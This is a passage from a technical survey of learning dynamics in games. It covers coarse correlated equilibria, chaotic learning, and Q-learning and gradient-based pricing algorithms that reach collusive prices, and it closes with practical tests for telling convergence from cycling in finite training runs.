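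But the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be large. In Shapley's game, exactly one of a player's three actions wins against each action of the opponent, so the player's best fixed action earns at least 1/3 against any record of the opponent's play. At most one player wins in each cell, so the two payoffs add up to at most 1. Every pair of payoffs within these limits belongs to some coarse correlated equilibrium. Players with low regret can therefore average 1/3 each, as at the Nash equilibrium, but also 1/2 each, or 2/3 for one and 1/3 for the other.

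A price war allows an even wider range of long-run outcomes. Two sellers with no costs face a buyer who pays at most 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. At the Nash equilibrium both charge 0. Now suppose both charge the same price in every round, and that this price exceeds q in a share 1/(eq) of rounds, for every q from 1/e up to 1. The price is then exactly 1 in 37% of rounds and averages 2/e, or 0.74. Each seller makes half the sales and earns 0.37 per round. A seller who had always charged some fixed q in that range would have sold whenever the other's price was higher, and would have earned q · 1/(eq), which is also 0.37, so neither seller has any regret. No coarse correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher average price, but every average from 0 to 0.74 is possible.

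Low regret does not determine which of these records a learning rule produces. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games*, Shi and Zhang (2020) call the notion quite weak for this reason and look for sharper results in games with more structure.

### Chaos

Under chaotic learning, two runs that start almost identically separate exponentially fast, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. If the exponent is 0.05 per update, an error of one millionth in the starting policy grows to 0.1 after about 230 updates. Knowing the starting policy ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 46 updates.

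Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, looked for chaos in randomly drawn two-player games with 50 actions per player. Their learners forget past payoffs at a rate α and respond to accumulated payoffs with strength β. In continuous time, this learning rule is natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus of strength τ = α/β. When the games were close to zero-sum and τ was large, play settled at a point. When the two players' payoffs were nearly uncorrelated and τ was small, play went into limit cycles or chaos. The probability of an action could then fall to 10⁻⁷² and later surge. In the most complicated cases, they argue, no observer could collect enough data to predict the next moves from past ones.

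With more players, play needs a larger τ to settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) shows that in games with very many actions and uncorrelated payoffs, play among p players has a stable resting point only if τ exceeds √(e(p−1)), which is 1.65 for two players and 4.9 for ten. These values assume payoffs are scaled so that an opponent's influence stays constant as the number of actions grows. In random zero-sum games, play between two players settles for any positive τ, but play among three or more can stay chaotic for τ up to some positive value.

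Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, use only the payoff table to estimate how often learning fails to converge. They follow the best replies, a subset of the arrows in the preference graph, and count how many actions per player lie on cycles and how many lie at pure equilibria. The predicted chance of failure is the share of these actions that lie on cycles. For example, it is 2/3 for a table with one pure equilibrium and one cycle that uses two actions of each player. They simulated six learning rules, including the replicator dynamic, on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, using 100 starting points per game. For every rule, the prediction explained more than three quarters of the variation in failure rates. With 10 actions per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of games have at least one cycle.

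These frequencies describe random tables, and Pangallo and colleagues do not claim that real games are typical of them. People design markets and auctions, perhaps in ways that avoid cycles.

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured training runs instead of averaged flows. They trained independent learners, including neural networks that estimate action values, on four two-action games and on a task in which three agents spread out over landmarks. For each run they computed the spread of the parameters, an estimated Lyapunov exponent and the correlation dimension. The correlation dimension is near 0 for a fixed point, near 1 for a cycle, and larger and fractional for chaos.

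| Game | Spread | Lyapunov exponent | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching pennies | 2.35 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Landmark task | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.44 |

The estimates differ clearly between matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, but they are harder to interpret on their own. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret a dimension of 0.44 as a fixed point in the prisoner's dilemma but as a noisy cycle in the landmark task. They treat positive exponents as evidence of chaos, yet describe matching pennies as cyclical. Noise alone can drive nearby points apart, so a small positive exponent estimated from a noisy run does not establish chaos. They acknowledge that the estimates may depend on how much of the early run they discard and how they project many parameters onto a few. These measures also don't show whether any player could do better.

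### Sellers who learn

Average behaviour can sometimes be forecast even when learning is chaotic. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that two simple algorithms learned chaotically in a prisoner's dilemma, but a formula for the share of time they cooperate still fitted the simulations well. The algorithms cooperated most of the time, even though defection always gives a higher payoff. This is relevant to competing sellers, since cooperation between them means high prices.

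Gradient learners who choose quantities have no such tendency. In the market from the earlier section on learning speeds, two firms sell at the price 1 − x − y. Their gradients are 1 − 2x − y and 1 − x − 2y, so the Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues −1 and −3. The game has a potential and is strongly monotone with μ = 1, so the firms reach the Nash quantities of 1/3 at every speed ratio κ. They earn 1/9 each, but would earn 1/8 each if both produced 1/4.

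Shi and Zhang prove a more general version for policy-gradient learners who each learn an average quantity and add random variation to it, such as Gaussian noise. They assume that the price falls at a constant or increasing rate as total output rises, and that marginal costs do not fall as output grows. If the price is also linear in output, or there are only two firms, the learners converge exponentially fast to the only equilibrium from any starting point. Learners also converged in a simulation with three firms and a quadratic price, which the theorem does not cover.

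When firms choose prices instead, a small undercut can win the whole market, and the usual monotonicity conditions fail. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener, 2026) still proves convergence for a class of games that includes first-price auctions and price competition for a fixed number of customers. Each seller knows only its own cost, and its strategy sets a price for every possible cost.

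Suppose that two sellers' costs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer pays at most 1. If both sellers ask 1 − a(1 − c) at cost c, the gradient dynamic keeps this form, and a follows

da/dt = 1/a − 2.

At a = 0 everyone asks the maximum price, at a = 1 everyone sells at cost, and at equilibrium a = ½. When all sellers charge high prices, prices fall quickly, because a small undercut then beats many possible rivals. Sellers starting at a = 0.1 reach a = 0.45 in 0.35 units of time. Convergence can be slower with more sellers. For auctions with n bidders, Bichler and colleagues prove an exponential rate for n = 2 and a rate of t^(−1/(n−2)) for larger n.

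The proof assumes that all sellers share one strategy and one update, so it does not cover independent learners. Bichler and colleagues leave open whether sellers still converge when they start with different strategies, learn at different rates or receive separate noise.

Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers learn independently. In one example, two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.5 or 2, and customers buy a total of 3 minus the lower price.

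| | Seller 2: price 2 | Seller 2: price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: price 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.25 |
| **Seller 1: price 0.5** | 1.25, 0 | 0.625, 0.625 |

The low price always earns more. Each seller uses Q-learning. It keeps an estimate of what each price earns, charges the price with the higher estimate except in occasional random experiments, and updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged.

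While both sellers charge 2, each seller's estimate for 2 stays near 1. A seller who experiments with 0.5 earns 1.25, so the estimate for 0.5 climbs until one seller switches to it. The other seller now earns nothing at 2 and soon switches too. Both then earn only 0.625, and their estimates for 0.5 drop. Their estimates for 2 are still close to 1, because neither has charged 2 often enough since the switch to learn that it now earns nothing. So both go back to 2. If the sellers start with equal estimates and experiment in 10% of rounds, the averaged equations have a resting point at which both prefer 2 about 95% of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza call this mechanism spontaneous coupling. It involves no threats, since these learners do not remember past prices.

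More random experimentation can leave only one long-run outcome, but the amount needed can be impractical. In a prisoner's dilemma where two players pay into a pool that grows by 80% and is then split equally, mutual defection becomes the only outcome once the learners act at random two thirds of the time. Learners usually act at random 10% of the time or less.

This happens because a seller learns much faster about the price it usually charges than about the other one. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner ends up preferring the dominant action if it updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate and every combination of the other players' actions keeps some minimum probability. A seller can equalize its update rates by working out after each round what the other price would have earned. Its estimate for a price of 2 then falls towards 0 as soon as the rival charges 0.5, and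 the sellers cannot return to high prices. Banchio and Mantegazza extend the result to a game with 100 possible prices and a cost of 2, where such learners end at one of the two equilibrium prices, 2.03 or 2.13.

REINFORCE corrects the same imbalance by dividing by the probability of the action. In the table above, if the rival charges 2 with probability h, the low price earns 0.625 − 0.375h more than the high one, a difference of at least 0.25. Under natural policy gradient, the log-odds of the low price therefore rise by at least 0.25 per unit of time. Sellers who start by charging 2 with probability 0.99 charge it with probability below 0.5 within 19 units of time. Low regret also rules out high prices here, unlike in the price war above, because a single price is best against everything the rival does. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, a 2026 survey, uses equilibrium of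 the one-round game as its standard of competitiveness. If the equilibrium only has to be coarse correlated, high prices can meet this standard, as the 0.74 example shows.

Memory can bring high prices back even for gradient learners. Suppose each seller charges 2 if both charged the same price in the last round, and 0.5 otherwise. A seller who undercuts gains 0.25 now and loses 0.375 in the next round, and then both return to 2. No deviation is profitable if the discount factor is above 2/3. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that policy-gradient learners and Q-learners who condition on recent play converge to such strict equilibria with high probability if they start close enough and take small steps. With patient players and enough memory, these equilibria can produce almost any feasible payoffs above each player's minmax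 value, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player by fixing their actions when that player responds as well as possible. The paper suggests treating the relative size of an equilibrium's basin as the chance of reaching it, but does not calculate any basins.

Learners with memory may keep prices high even when threats of punishment do not sustain those prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated a well-known experiment in which Q-learners appear to punish undercutting, then switched learning off and tested the finished policies. The high prices were robust, but the apparent punishment did not explain them. In their account, the sellers keep prices high because they never try the profitable deviations.

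*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that sellers whose pricing software repeatedly fits a mistaken model of demand and then chooses the best price for it can also end up above the competitive price, even when they experiment independently. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews some evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

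Whether the sellers use AI matters less for forecasting prices than whether they learn about untried prices as fast as about usual ones, whether they remember past rounds, and whether their model of demand is right.

### Testing a finite run

A few tests can distinguish slow convergence from recurrence in a finite training run. It helps to add up the step sizes first, because their sum is the flow time the run covers. A million steps of size 1/n cover only about 14 units, which may be too little for two laps of a cycle, so a constant step size is better for testing.

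The most important quantity to track is exploitability, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. It falls towards zero if the run is converging to an equilibrium, even slowly. A flat policy curve is not enough to show convergence. In Shapley's game, the policies can stay almost still for a long time near a cell such as (1,1), but exploitability stays well above zero because player 2 could gain 1 by switching. For neural networks, one has to estimate exploitability by training a new opponent against the frozen policies, and the opponent's gain is only a lower bound.

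The next comparison is between the exploitability of the current policies and that of the average of past policies, which is played by drawing a stored policy at random for each episode. In a zero-sum game, low exploitability for the average but high exploitability for the current policies indicates cycling, as on the closed orbits of matching pennies. In a general-sum game, both can stay high, as in Shapley's game.

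Halving the step size distinguishes the remaining cases if the second run takes twice as many steps, so that both runs cover the same flow time.

| What the run is doing | Effect of halving the step size |
|---|---|
| Converging slowly | Nearly the same curve |
| Hovering near an attracting equilibrium because of noise | The mean squared distance halves |
| Following an attracting cycle of the flow | The cycle keeps its size |
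| Spiralling outwards because of finite steps | The distance grows at about half the rate |

Varying κ then shows whether the difference in learning speeds matters. If the oscillations stop above some κ, the equilibrium was probably unstable at equal speeds. In that case, the run may have settled at a point that is best for a leader but is not a Nash equilibrium, so exploitability needs another check. If the oscillations only change shape, as in matching pennies, the game lacks damping, and the learners need an entropy bonus or a different algorithm.

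Repeating a run with different random seeds and starting policies gives an estimate of how likely each outcome is. Eight runs are few, because an outcome with a probability of 10% has a 43% chance of appearing in none of them. With 30 runs, that chance falls to 4%. Sanders and colleagues also observed long, chaotic-looking stretches, some of which collapsed suddenly to a fixed point. A single run that stops during such a stretch looks permanently chaotic, so more seeds help here too.

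Finally, one can freeze the policies from different seeds and pair them with each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with their sellers and found that the high prices belonged to a narrow basin specific to the pair that had trained together. Exploitability within the original pair would not reveal this, because it measures each policy only against its original partner.
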